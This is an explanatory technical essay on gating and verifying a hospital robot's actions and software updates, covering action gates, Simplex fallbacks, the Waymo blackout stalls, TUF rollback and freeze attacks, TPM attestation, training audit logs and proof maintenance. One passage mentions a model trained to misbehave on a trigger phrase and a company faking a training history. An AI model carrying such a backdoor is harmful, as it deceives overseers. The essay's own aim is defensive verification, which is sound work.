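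Even fresh evidence can go out of date between the check and the action. Salfeld-Nebgen's expiry times limit this delay but can't eliminate it. The prototype by He and Yu gives a destructive action a permission that typically lasts 300 seconds, and checks some conditions again immediately before the action. A 300-second limit may be reasonable for shutting down an unused server, but a check that old would be useless as evidence that a corridor is empty, because a person walking at 1.5 metres per second can cover 450 metres in that time.

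He and Yu tested their gate on 10,000 simulated requests to change cloud computing systems. It stopped or escalated all 2,400 unsafe requests, while a simpler policy check let 336 through. The average decision took 58 milliseconds, and 99% took less than 172. The results show that the gate enforced its rules against faults that the researchers chose themselves. They report that it processed all 2,000 emergency requests, but they give no overall rate of wrongly refused requests, which matters because a gate that refused everything would also stop every unsafe request.

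### When standing still is dangerous

The halt rule protects people only if the machine has somewhere safe to stop. A delivery robot can usually brake and wait, as long as it isn't blocking a fire exit. A car that brakes in a motorway lane may cause a crash, and an aircraft in flight can't stop. For cars and aircraft, the safe state has to include some movement, and something reliable must control that movement.

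In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a well-known solution called the Simplex architecture. It has a complex controller that has not been fully verified, a simple, fully verified controller, and a small decision program that switches between them. Sha cited the Boeing 777 as an example, whose backup flight controller used control laws from the older 747.

The decision program has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent an accident. Let $R$ be the set of states from which the simple controller can bring the system to the safe state without an accident. The complex controller may carry out an action only if every state the action could lead to before the next check is in $R$. Otherwise the simple controller takes over, and it can still reach the safe state because the present state is in $R$. Staying in $R$ is therefore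 an invariant, whatever the complex controller does.

Suppose the robot is travelling at its top speed of 1.5 metres per second towards a closed door. It can slow down by 1 metre per second every second, so it needs

$$\frac{1.5^2}{2 \times 1} = 1.125 \text{ metres}$$

to stop. If the decision program runs every 0.1 seconds, the robot covers another 0.15 metres before the next check. The planner can therefore keep control while the door is at least 1.275 metres away. At 1.27 metres the simple controller brakes, and the robot stops about 14 centimetres short. If the decision program waited until the door was 1 metre away, the robot would hit it at 0.5 metres per second, even with a perfect simple controller.

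The simple controller must also work when the evidence is missing. If it needs the hospital's network to find a parking place, a network failure cuts off the evidence and disables the fallback at the same time.

Driving standards call the result of a fallback a minimal risk condition. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) uses the definition from the engineering standard SAE J3016, which is a condition to which a person or the automated system may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't be completed. The definition doesn't limit how much risk may remain. The legal scholar Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, has campaigned for such a limit for four years. In Smith's view, a car that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably doesn't qualify as level 4, the level at which a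 car handles its own fallback.

Regulators have not settled the question either. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. Two months earlier, SAE's *Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026) pointed out that the draft regulation didn't require a report when a vehicle reached its minimal risk condition in an unsafe place. The draft also didn't define "unsafe place".

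### When everything stops at once

Firefox runs an add-on, a small program that extends the browser, only if a chain of certificates connects its signature to Mozilla, the browser's maker. On 4 May 2019 one certificate in the middle of that chain expired. Each browser rechecked its add-ons about once a day, so over the following hours add-ons stopped working for more and more users, although nobody had tampered with them. Mozilla later explained that the staff who knew about the expiry date had wrongly believed that Firefox ignored it. (Some DNS resolvers, which look up internet addresses, failed for a similar reason after a planned key change in 2018.)

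Mozilla began sending out a new certificate within 12 hours, through a channel it normally used for experiments. Users who had turned that channel off had to wait for a new version of the browser. The stop also removed a protection from Tor Browser, a modified Firefox for people who need anonymity, by disabling the add-on that blocks dangerous scripts. As a temporary measure, the Tor Project advised users to switch off signature checking.

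On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they can cross, and stay stopped until they get an answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the requests created a backlog.

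Waymo (2026) gave the regulator a more detailed account in a filing on 30 January. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. No notable problem arose until about 5 pm, when requests rose well above their usual level. Some cars then waited at dark junctions, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. The fleet had 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car couldn't proceed without help. Over 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, so people had to retrieve a car in fewer than 64 cases. Waymo cautions that ordinary traffic caused some of the stops.

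The filing mentions two cars that emergency workers moved by hand. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative said at a hearing of the regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". The city's experience sounds worse, as KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times and that emergency workers waited 53 minutes for an answer at least once.

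Each car followed a rule that is sensible when a single car requests help and gets a quick answer. But the power cut made many cars send requests to the same remote workers at once. Suppose, for illustration, that the workers can answer 1,200 requests an hour and receive 1,500. After one hour, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one takes 15 minutes to reach the front. The queue keeps growing as long as requests arrive faster than the workers can answer them. Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, who saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

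Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden increases in such requests. The company can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask less often. This relaxes the check, which is reasonable if the extra information makes the remote worker's answer unnecessary. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence for that, but Waymo doesn't say how many of them the cars made without confirmation.

The hospital could make either mistake. If all its robots rely on one certificate, they could all stop the night it expires. The hospital should set alarms to go off well before anything expires, give robots different renewal dates, and rehearse what staff would do if the whole fleet stopped.

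### A hundred false stops for every real one

Even a gate that works well will mostly stop good steps. Suppose the robot takes 10,000 steps a day, one step in 100,000 is bad, and the gate catches every bad step but also stops 0.1% of the sound ones. It then makes about ten false stops a day and one true stop every ten days. When the robot stops, the chance that something is really wrong is

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 10} \approx 1\%.$$

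If each stop takes a nurse five minutes, the gate takes up 50 minutes of nursing time a day. There is a 37% chance that the first hundred stops are all false alarms. By then, someone on the ward will probably have suggested switching the check off, which would seem reasonable from the ward's experience. But switching it off would let about 37 bad steps a year take effect.

| Sound steps that the gate stops | False stops a day | Share of stops that are real |
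|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 50% |

False stops outnumber true ones until the gate's error rate falls to the rate of bad steps. Small tests can't establish an error rate that low. Zhou's system raised no false alarms in 90 runs with 630 tool calls. If those calls were independent, the false-stop rate could still be as high as 0.47% at 95% confidence, which would mean 47 false stops a day for the robot.

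The easiest improvement is to treat missing evidence differently from bad evidence. When an answer is late, the robot can wait in its safe state and ask once more. If late answers cause nine in ten false stops, this would leave about one false stop a day. The robot shouldn't automatically retry after a rejection, because each retry gives a bad step another chance to be accepted. If a gate wrongly accepts a bad step once in 1,000 independent attempts, the step has about a 10% chance of getting through in 100 attempts.

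The hospital can also put fewer steps through the gate. Salfeld-Nebgen reserves the gate for high-stakes actions because of its overhead, as do He and Yu. If the proved filter covers ordinary driving, only the about 200 steps a day that open a drawer or a door need outside evidence. At the same error rate, the robot would stop falsely once every five days. Making each stop less disruptive also helps. A robot that can't confirm its route might continue at walking pace to the nearest parking bay under the simple controller, so nobody on the ward would have to deal with it.

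Staff will sometimes need to override the gate, for instance when a patient needs insulin and the badge reader is broken. In He and Yu's system, emergency actions fall under a separate policy that can change how many votes the gate needs. The permission still covers only the named action, typically expires after 120 seconds, and leaves a record that someone must review. For the robot, a senior nurse could open one drawer once but couldn't disable the gate for the rest of the shift.

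Finally, somebody should regularly test the gate by sending it a request it ought to refuse, with the medicine drawer empty and the motors disconnected. Justified stops happen only once every ten days, and staff might well welcome fewer interruptions, so a gate that had begun to accept everything could go unnoticed for weeks.

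## Authorising and recording an update

Under the halt rule, the hospital robot would keep running version 1 unless version 2 arrived with evidence that version 1 can check. Version 2 has a new distance sensor and a changed filter, so its release hash and final measurement differ from version 1's. Perrier (2026) observes in *Deconstructing Superintelligence* that ordinary software relies on external supports, such as source control, attestation and institutional records, to keep its identity across such changes. A system that can rewrite those supports loses them. The robot may therefore download and install an update, but it should hold none of the keys that approve one.

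### From source code to a running robot

Suppose every update needs signatures from two of three people: the manufacturer's chief engineer, the hospital's safety officer and an outside assessor. Version 2 then enters the chain as follows.

1. The manufacturer and the hospital compile the same source code with the same tools on separate machines, and compare the results byte for byte.
2. They hash the release and calculate the register value that the robot's TPM should report once version 2 is running.
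3. The proof checker tests the evidence that the new version is still safe.
4. At least two of the three approvers sign the update record.
5. The hospital publishes the record in the log and collects an inclusion proof and the witnesses' signatures.
6. A technician parks the robot, disconnects its motors and fits the new sensor. Version 1's update routine checks the record, the signatures and the inclusion proof, and writes version 2 to a spare part of the storage.
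7. The robot restarts in version 2 and sends an attestation report. The technician reconnects the motors only if the report matches the record.
8. After a trial period, the hospital logs the outcome and stops accepting version 1's measurements.

The hospital publishes the record before installing anything. A thief with two approvers' keys could still install a bad version, but only by leaving its hash in a log that the insurer and the regulator also read. If publication came after installation, the thief could skip publishing the record.

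Rolling back to version 1 needs its own test, because the engineers wrote that version's filter for the old sensor, which reports millimetres. If the new sensor reports tenths of a millimetre, version 1 would calculate that a person 1.5 metres away is 15 metres away, and let the robot drive at full speed. Restoring version 1 would then be more dangerous than keeping a faulty version 2. The engineers should instead prepare a release that combines version 1's planner with a filter for the new sensor, prove that filter, and store the release on the robot before step 7.

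### The update record

| Field | Entry for version 2 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 2 | The robot refuses a number no higher than its last |
| Robots | 1 to 12, with the new sensor | Keeps the release off robots with the old sensor |
| Old release | 7c1e… | The robot must be running exactly this |
| New release | e04b… | Identifies the program that the approvers accept |
| Source and build tools | 19aa…, 5d07… | Lets anyone repeat the build |
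| Expected register value | b3f2… | The verifier compares it with the attestation |
| Specification | 88c0… | Identifies the speed rule that the proof is about |
| Evidence | Proof 41d9…, checker 0e6b…, test report c7a5… | Lets an auditor repeat the checks |
| Way back | Release 2a9c…, with its own proof and test report | Limits what staff may install if version 2 fails |
| Expiry | 30 days after signing | Cancels an approval that nobody used |
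| Log checkpoint | Root f610…, 48,211 entries | Shows that the approval came after this checkpoint |
| Approvers | Chief engineer, safety officer | Two signatures over all the other fields |

Each update record includes the old release's hash, so it links two particular versions. Without the hash, staff could apply version 2 to a robot that had missed an earlier update, a combination nobody had tested. If two approved records contain the same old release's hash, the chain has forked, and anyone who reads the log can see both branches.

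The evidence field holds hashes because a note that the proof "passed" would be useless if the checker later turned out to be faulty. After the Lean bugs of July 2026, a hospital with such records could have listed every update that relied on an affected version and rechecked their proofs.

No standard specifies these fields. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a common tamper-evident ledger for the fine-tuning, deployment and monitoring of language models, and leaves the minimum evidence for each sector to future standards.

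### Why an honest update looks like tampering

If only the filter changes, from $F_1$ to $F_2$, the robot's last register value changes from $H(r_2 \,\|\, H(F_1))$ to $H(r_2 \,\|\, H(F_2))$. A verifier that knows only the first value will reject the second, just as it would reject the value produced by an attacker's filter. It cannot distinguish a legitimate update from an attack by comparing the values, because a hash does not reveal how its inputs differ. The verifier needs to learn from someone it trusts that $F_2$ is acceptable.

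The approvers can sign a list of expected values, which the verifier loads before the robot restarts. The list should include only values for software combinations that the engineers have tested. If the hospital permits two versions each of the bootloader, the operating system and the filter, there are eight possible final values, but the engineers may have tested only two of the combinations.

Alternatively, the verifier can accept any measurement the approvers have signed. Nobody then has to reconfigure the verifier at each update, which helps if the insurer and the regulator run their own verifiers. But, as with secure boot, the verifier will still accept old releases unless something else rules them out.

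The same problem affects secrets. A TPM can lock a secret, such as the key to the robot's encrypted storage, and release it only when the registers hold particular values. This stops a thief who starts the robot with other software from reading patients' delivery records, but it also locks out version 2. *Brave New Trusted Boot World*, a design post from 2022, calls hashes used this way "brittle", because every system update means renewing them for every secret that depends on them.

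*Dropping pcr-oracle in user space Full Disk Encryption* (Planas, 2026) describes two remedies that the Linux distribution openSUSE has used. In the older one, a file on the unencrypted part of the disk lists the permitted register values, and the TPM releases the disk key if the registers match the list and the file has a valid signature. After an update, the system writes and signs a new file. However, the TPM will still accept the old file's signature, so an attacker can copy that file and the old operating system, wait until someone publishes a security hole in the old system, and put both back.

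The newer remedy stores the policy inside the TPM, protected by a recovery PIN. An update replaces the stored policy, so an old copy on the disk is useless. systemd, the software that manages start-up on most Linux systems, includes a tool that predicts the register values for the permitted variants of each component and writes the resulting policy to the TPM. This method relies on a TPM feature that dates from 2016, so some older devices don't support it. Planas reports that openSUSE's tool will nevertheless drop the signed files, partly because of the rollback problem. Poettering (2024), in *PCR signing / enrolling on UKI and validation by systemd-cryptenroll*, explained that systemd could not combine the two methods, so they can't simply serve as backups for each other.

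The robot has to change the policy while version 1 is still running, because version 2 can't unlock anything until the policy permits it. The safest sequence is to permit both versions before the restart and remove version 1 after the trial. The robot can then start either version if the power fails partway through the update. During the trial, though, an attacker can also start version 1, so the trial should be short.

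On openSUSE, the key that signs the older kind of policy can be stored on the same machine's encrypted disk. This suits a laptop whose owner is the only person approving updates, but on the robot it would let an intruder who had taken over version 1 approve any successor.

### Rollback and freezing

Neither a rollback attack nor a freeze attack requires a forged signature. In a rollback attack, someone reinstalls an old release that has a known flaw but carries the approvers' genuine signatures. In a freeze attack, someone hides a newer release by continuing to send the robot an old reply to its update checks.

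The Update Framework (TUF) is a specification for software updaters that addresses both attacks. Work on it began in 2009, after Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. TUF divides signing authority among four roles, each of which can require signatures from several keys.

| Role | What it signs | What a thief with only its keys can do |
|---|---|---|
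| Root | The list of keys for every role | Replace all the other roles |
| Targets | The hash and size of each release | Approve a bad release, but not deliver it |
| Snapshot | The current version number of each targets file | Little without the timestamp key |
| Timestamp | The hash of the current snapshot file, with an expiry date | Prolong a freeze |

An automatic process has to sign new timestamps frequently, so the timestamp key stays on a connected computer, where it is easiest to steal. TUF recommends keeping the keys for the other three roles offline. The updater first checks for a new root file, then fetches the timestamp, the snapshot, the targets file and the release, in that order. Each signed file must have enough valid signatures, a version number no lower than the one the updater already holds, and an expiry date in the future. The snapshot also prevents an attacker from combining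 files that were never current together, such as a new planner with an old filter.

Suppose the timestamp role signs a new file every hour, and each file is valid for 24 hours. The manufacturer publishes an urgent fix at 09:00, but an attacker on the hospital's network keeps sending the robot the file from 08:00. The file's signatures are valid and no version number has decreased, so the updater reports nothing. At 08:00 the next day, the file expires and the updater reports a possible freeze, 23 hours after the fix was published. A shorter expiry would expose the attack sooner but cause more false alarms when the network failed.

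The Update Framework can't force an update through a blocked network, and it doesn't specify how the software that uses it should respond. When the file expires, the robot should install nothing and alert the staff, but continue its deliveries with its current version. An expiry date shouldn't switch off software that already works, as happened when a Firefox certificate expired.

The defence against a freeze relies on the robot's clock, so setting the clock back a week makes the expired file valid again. An attacker who can rewrite the robot's disk can also defeat the defence against rollback, by restoring the old version numbers stored there along with the old software. To prevent this, a TPM can hold a counter that software can raise but never lower. If the robot refuses any release numbered below the counter, it will refuse the old software even after the disk is restored.

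Such a counter can also block a necessary rollback. If the robot raises it to 2 as soon as version 2 starts, and version 2 then fails, the robot can't go back to anything numbered 1. The hospital should therefore raise the counter only at the end of the trial. If a fault appears later, the approvers can reissue the way-back release as number 3, with its own record, so that the log shows they decided to run the older code.

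Rising version numbers also allow what The Update Framework (TUF) calls a fast-forward attack. An attacker who has stolen the timestamp key signs a file with an enormous version number, and the updater then rejects every genuine file as too old. In TUF, the root role fixes this by replacing the timestamp and snapshot keys, after which the updater deletes the stored files and accepts lower numbers again. A hardware counter can't be reset this way, so the robot should raise it only to the number in an approved record.

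### Changing the program inside a recursive proof

A recursive proof shows that the same program $F$ ran correctly at every step. If version 2 uses a new program, the hospital could end the old proof and start another, but nothing would connect the two, so an operator could run a test build for one night and restart the approved program in the morning.

To close this gap, the designers make the program's hash part of the state. The state becomes a pair $(p, s)$, in which $p$ is the hash of the current program and $s$ is its data. Every proof is now about a fixed set of rules, which permits two kinds of step:

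$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Run:}\quad & (p, s) \to (p,\, F(s)) && \text{if } H(F) = p\\
\text{Update:}\quad & (p, s) \to (p',\, M(s)) && \text{if an approved record permits } p \to p' \text{ with } M
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $M$ is a small program that converts the stored data to the new version's format. For an update, the proof includes a check of the approvers' signatures on the record. By the same induction as before, a reader who checks the latest proof learns that each step ran under the program in force at the time, and that the approvers accepted every change of program. Installing the test build and then removing it would now require two approved records. The reader doesn't learn which versions ran, unless the state also includes a running hash of the update records.

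Mina, a blockchain that uses recursive proofs, lets people change programs in a similar way. Each program's account stores a verification key, which the network uses to check proofs that the program ran correctly. o1Labs' *ZkApp Upgradability* demonstrates this with a program that adds 2 to a stored number. A new version adds 4 and has a different verification key. Once the owner replaces the key, proofs from the old version fail, but the stored number stays the same.

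The network identifies each stored value only by its position, so o1Labs warns that a new version will misread the values if it lists them in a different order. Suppose the robot stored its distance threshold, 2000 millimetres, next to its speed limit, 1000 millimetres per second, and version 2 swapped their order. The robot would slow down only for people within 1 metre, and only to 2 metres per second. Every signature and proof of execution would still be valid, so the approvers have to review $M$ as carefully as the program.

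The account also has a permission that determines who may replace the key. According to Mina Protocol, the setting "signature" requires the owner's signature, "proof" requires a valid proof from the current program, and "impossible" rules out any change. With "proof", the old program contains the conditions for accepting its successor, as the chain requires. Zellic's *Upgradability of Mina contracts*, part of a security review of a token bridge, reports that three contracts had the default setting, which let the deployer change their behaviour alone, so even users who checked every proof still depended on the deployer's signing key.

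A change to the proof system is harder, since it affects the fixed rules. Mina Protocol's *Network Upgrades* records such a change, called Mesa, on 3 September 2026. o1Labs' *Upgrading zkApps to MESA (o1js 3.0)* explains that proofs made with the old keys stopped verifying, so a program set to "proof" could no longer approve its own replacement. Accounts set to "proof" or "impossible" therefore fall back to "signature", which o1Labs says is to let owners repair programs that the upgrade has broken. Once the owner installs a new key, the account returns to its old setting.

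This sensibly keeps people's programs usable, but it weakens the promise. The owner can install different logic at the same time, and the fallback has no deadline. Changes are therefore "impossible" only until the next such network upgrade, after which users have to trust whoever holds a single signing key. An owner who has lost that key can't upgrade the program. A hospital that needed a similar fallback could require all three approvers' signatures and publish the record first. It could also copy a test that Mina Protocol asks developers to report, in which a call must fail after the network upgrade and succeed once the new verification key is in place.

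### Logging how a model changed

Retraining the planner changes its weights, the numbers that determine its output, which nobody can review as they would source code. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, treat a hash of the weights as part of a model's identity, but caution that a credential identifying an agent can't guarantee how it will behave. An update record for the planner should include hashes of the training data, the training program and its settings, as well as the weights.

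Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AuditableLLM*, go further and log every training step. Each record contains an identifier, a description of the operation $\mu_t$, a hash of the change in the weights $h_{\Delta\theta_t}$, the previous chain value and the time $t$. The chain value is

$$h_t = H\big(h_{t-1} \,\|\, H(\mu_t \,\|\, h_{\Delta\theta_t} \,\|\, t)\big).$$

The formula doesn't include the separate identifier, which may show whose request led to the change, so the chain protects that identifier only if the description also includes it.

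The system was tested on a language model with a billion weights by fine-tuning a small add-on to predict film ratings. Logging increased the time for 1,000 steps from 59.6 to 63.0 seconds (5.7%), or 3.4 milliseconds a step. Each record took 611 bytes, and checking 1,000 records took about 0.04 seconds. Accuracy was 55.2% with logging and 55.4% without. The checker detected every deleted, reordered or corrupted record in 20 trials of each.

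Those trials altered the log without recomputing the later hashes. The published checking procedure doesn't compare the final hash with an outside checkpoint, so it would accept an altered log whose later hashes had been recomputed. Adding that comparison would fix this, but it wouldn't stop a dishonest company from training the model in private and then writing a consistent "fake history" that ends with the right weights, a problem that Li and colleagues acknowledge but exclude.

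The system also logs unlearning, in which a company tries to remove the influence of particular data from a model without retraining it from scratch. A patient might request this if the planner had learned from journeys to their room. Li and colleagues tested for leftover influence with an attack that guesses whether an example was in the training data. The attack scored 0.66 on the original model, 0.59 after unlearning and 0.54 on a model retrained without the data, where 0.5 is chance. The log was intact, but the model still revealed more about the deleted data than the retrained one did.

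The paper's other measure of forgetting is hard to interpret. The retrained model predicted only 24% of the deleted ratings correctly. Those ratings were a random tenth of the training set, so the model should have predicted them about as well as other ratings it had never seen. For comparison, fine-tuned models scored about 55% on the validation set. The paper doesn't explain the gap, but the measured overhead of logging doesn't depend on this result.

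Proving deletion to an outsider is harder still. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) argues that even retraining from scratch can't prove it, because an outsider has no evidence of what the company did.

### Proving how a model was trained

A log must be tied to real computation to rule out a fake history. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after every step, together with a hash of the data, in a signed chain. The system then reruns about 1% of the steps, chosen at random, and compares the results. For a model with 2 billion weights, this increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

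If these repeats were the only check, a single invalid step would escape detection 99% of the time, and the chance of catching a cheat would reach 99% only after 459 invalid steps. The fingerprints also protect against someone who swaps the weights between steps. In tests, the system detected almost every attempt to add, remove or substitute training data in amounts that earlier research had found harmful. However, the fast version relies on a deliberately obscured program that signs the chain on the trainer's own computer. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge the program's behaviour, extract its code or alter it unnoticed. After TEE.fail, it would be unwise to rely on that assumption against a well-funded company that controls the computer.

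A proposal from June 2026 aims at the largest models. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, want to let an auditor check a training run without seeing the model or its data. (A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing except that the statement is true.) The company first publishes a hash that covers the model's design, the dataset and the initial weights. The design then has three kinds of proof:

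- A genesis proof shows that one full training step, on data the auditor picks at random, follows the published plan.
- Step proofs do the same for randomly chosen parts of later steps, using hashes that the company publishes during training.
- An attestation made in advance commits the company to a limit, such as a maximum amount of computation. Each step proof updates a running total and fails if the total exceeds the limit.

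To guard against a fake history, the design has devices on the cables between the computers record the traffic independently, so that the company isn't the only source of evidence.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the scheme would add 2–10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, or $2–10 million on a $100 million run. Most of that pays for making the computation exactly repeatable, a cost they measured on a model with 7 billion weights. The estimate excludes clusters that split each layer across several processors, which would cost more. They expect a working prototype to take about three years and list 13 open problems. The riskiest is a proof of backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust the weights, which they write nobody has demonstrated for even a million weights. They presumably mean in the floating-point arithmetic that processors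 use, since they also cite a system that proves backpropagation for fine-tuning a much larger model in simplified arithmetic.

The checks would also be statistical. Testing 4,605 random entries of a result has about a $10^{-20}$ chance of missing faults that affect 1% of the entries, but about a 63% chance of missing faults that affect one entry in 10,000. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their parts for each input, both of which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider increasingly important to frontier models.

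Even a complete proof would show only that the company followed its published plan. If training on the dataset made the model behave badly when given a certain phrase, the proof would still confirm that the company had trained it on that dataset. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) therefore treats proofs of training steps separately from proofs of particular properties. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof of the second kind, which shows that committed weights reach a claimed score on declared test sequences. This is direct evidence of behaviour, but only on those sequences, and a company that knows them in advance can train on them. The auditor should therefore choose the sequences after the company has committed to the weights.

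The hospital has an easier option because its planner is small. It can make the training exactly repeatable, run it again on a second machine of the same type, and compare the hashes of the weights. Matching hashes would confirm which data and settings produced the new planner. But a planner that had learned to park across fire exits would also pass this check. To find that fault before withdrawing the old version, the hospital would have to run trial journeys past those exits.

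## Showing that safety proofs still hold after an update

Before approving an update, the hospital has to know which of its old proofs still apply. Retraining the planner doesn't affect the proof of the robot's speed limit, but rewriting the filter requires a new proof. A new distance sensor is harder to assess. It can make the robot unsafe while every proof remains valid, because the full argument for the speed limit includes parts that a proof checker can't test.

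### The speed limit as an invariant

Suppose the engineers have fixed the original filter's two faults, late braking and negative speeds, and "speed" now means speed in either direction. The argument depends on four claims.

| Part | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | For every reading and every request, it returns at most 1.5 m/s, and at most 0.9 m/s if the reading is 3.8 m or less | Proof about the code |
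| Sensor | Every 0.1 seconds it gives the filter a reading within 0.1 m of the true distance | Measurements |
| Motors | They keep to the returned speed, and brake at 1 m/s² when they have to slow down | Measurements |
| People | Nobody approaches faster than 1.5 m/s or appears suddenly at close range | Observation on the wards |

Let $x$ be the distance to the nearest person in metres and $u$ the robot's speed in metres per second. If $u$ is at least 1, braking to 1 metre per second takes $u-1$ seconds. In that time the robot and an approaching person together close a gap of

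$$g(u) = 1.5(u-1) + \frac{u^2-1}{2},$$

where the first term is the person's walk and the second is the robot's own travel. The invariant is

$$u < 1 \quad\text{or}\quad x > 2 + g(u).$$

This implies the speed limit. If someone is within 2 metres, the second condition is false, because $g(u)$ is never negative, so $u$ must be below 1. The invariant holds at the start, when the robot is standing still, and each step of 0.1 seconds preserves it:

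- If the reading is above 3.8 metres, the true distance is above 3.7. It can shrink by at most 0.3 metres before the next reading, which leaves more than 3.4. Even at top speed the invariant needs only $2 + g(1.5) = 3.375$.
- If the reading is 3.8 metres or less and the robot is moving at 1 metre per second or faster, it brakes. The gap shrinks by no more than $g(u)$ does, so the invariant still holds.
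- If the reading is 3.8 metres or less and the robot is slower than that, the filter keeps it below 1 metre per second.

### A new planner, a new filter and a new sensor

None of the proofs depends on the planner, because the filter's claim covers every request. After installing a new planner, the hospital has to confirm only that the filter's hash is unchanged and that the planner can still reach the motors only through the filter. However, if the two share a processor, a planner with a larger neural network could slow the filter down. With a reading every 0.2 seconds, the distance could shrink from 3.7 metres to 3.1 before the filter reacts, and the invariant would fail. The filter therefore needs reserved processor time.

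When an update replaces the filter, the engineers must prove the claim about the filter again for the new machine code. The rest of the argument depends on that claim and not on the code, so it still holds. If a tool has only rewritten the filter to run faster, the engineers can keep the old proof and instead prove that the old and new filters return the same speed for every reading and request.

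Changing the claim itself has wider effects. Suppose the engineers lower the threshold to 3.5 metres so that the robot arrives sooner. They could easily prove that the code uses the new threshold. But a reading just above 3.5 metres can correspond to a true distance of 3.4 metres, which could fall to 3.1 metres before the next reading, so the invariant fails.

Suppose the new sensor's readings can be wrong by 0.3 metres. The proof checker will still accept every proof, because the filter hasn't changed and the proofs assume the sensor's accuracy. But when the sensor reads just above 3.8 metres, the actual distance can now be 3.5 metres, and it could fall to 3.2 before the next reading. The calculation allows an error of at most 0.125 metres, so engineers have to test the sensor against that limit, in dim corridors as well as on a bench. The update record should list each assumption with its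 number and the hardware it depends on, so that replacing a part also invalidates the old measurements.

Version 2 of the robot had a new sensor and a changed filter, so it needed new measurements and a new proof. Version 3 needs a proof for its rewritten filter and a check that its retrained planner doesn't delay the filter.

### How engineers maintain proofs

The robot's safety argument still holds after many changes because each part meets a short specification that the other parts rely on. Engineers try to structure large systems the same way, and then maintain the proofs as follows.

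1. Divide the system into modules and state precisely what each one promises at its interface.
2. After a change, find the lemmas that depend on the changed module, then the lemmas that depend on those. The search can stop at any interface where the old promise still holds.
3. Repair the lemmas that fail.
4. Recheck every proof from the beginning, in case someone missed a dependency, and compare the final statement with the old one, in case a repair has weakened it.

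Proofs often break for trivial reasons. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of proof engineering, gives an example from the proof checker Coq (now Rocq), which can name a proof's hypotheses automatically. A small change to a theorem may change those names and break a proof whose reasoning is still correct. Automatic solvers have a similar problem. According to Lean (2026), whose founder also created the solver Z3, minor edits to code broke Z3's proofs about whole programs. These failures waste time but don't endanger anyone, because the gate blocks the update. The new sensor is more dangerous because all the old proofs still pass.

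Small modules also reduce verification work. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), which presents the operating system LionsOS, cites a finding that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. Under that rule, splitting a specification into ten equal, independent parts would cut the total effort to a tenth. The real saving is smaller, because someone also has to prove that the parts fit together.

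### What upkeep cost the seL4 project

The finding about specification size comes from seL4, an operating system kernel, the core program that controls access to a computer's processor and memory. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and that proving the code matches its specification took about 165,000 lines, or 19 per line of code. Estimates of the original effort range from 12 to 20 person-years, probably because they count reusable tools differently. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* gives the lower figure and a cost of $350 per line of code, or about $3 million in total.

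Changing the kernel also took a lot of work. When the team added reply capabilities, a feature for answering messages between programs, verifying the kernel again took about a person-year, or 5–8% of the original effort. A 2013 review of the kernel's history, quoted in *QED at Large*, called verification "a powerful disincentive to changing the kernel". This disincentive delays useful changes as well as keeping out careless ones.

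The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines, according to *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023). The researchers on that project wanted to prove that programs can't leak secrets through the timing of their operations. This required a specification that recorded which memory addresses the kernel touched, so even operations that only read data would change the recorded state. Adding this record to the existing specification could have disrupted proofs throughout the kernel, so they built a separate model for timing and left the old proofs unchanged.

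AI agents have greatly reduced the effort of routine proof maintenance. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a project in which agents verified xv6, a small operating system. The proofs concern the compiled kernel, so any change to the source moves addresses and affects every proof that contains one. The project updated the source 26 times and measured the effort for 25 of them. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The longest took 12.2 hours, because a new check in the source changed the specification as well as the addresses. All 25 together used 1.8% of the project's agent time.

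Most of these updates were mechanical, so the 35-minute figure should not be compared with seL4's person-year for a new feature. In both projects, changing what the kernel did took far more work than moving code around. For a filter as small as the robot's, AI agents could probably write a new proof every week.

### Claude's proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced Claude's proofs for 123 libraries. The proofs came from a pipeline that can produce a new proof after every change. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the pipeline works.

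Many open-source projects keep fuzz harnesses, which are short programs that feed a library random data to try to make it crash. The pipeline compiles a library and its harness into one program, with extra checks that turn invalid memory accesses into crashes. It then automatically generates the statement that this program never crashes on any input below 64 megabytes. Claude writes a proof and Rocq checks it. If Claude finds a bug, it patches the library, the pipeline generates a new statement for the patched program, and Claude proves that instead.

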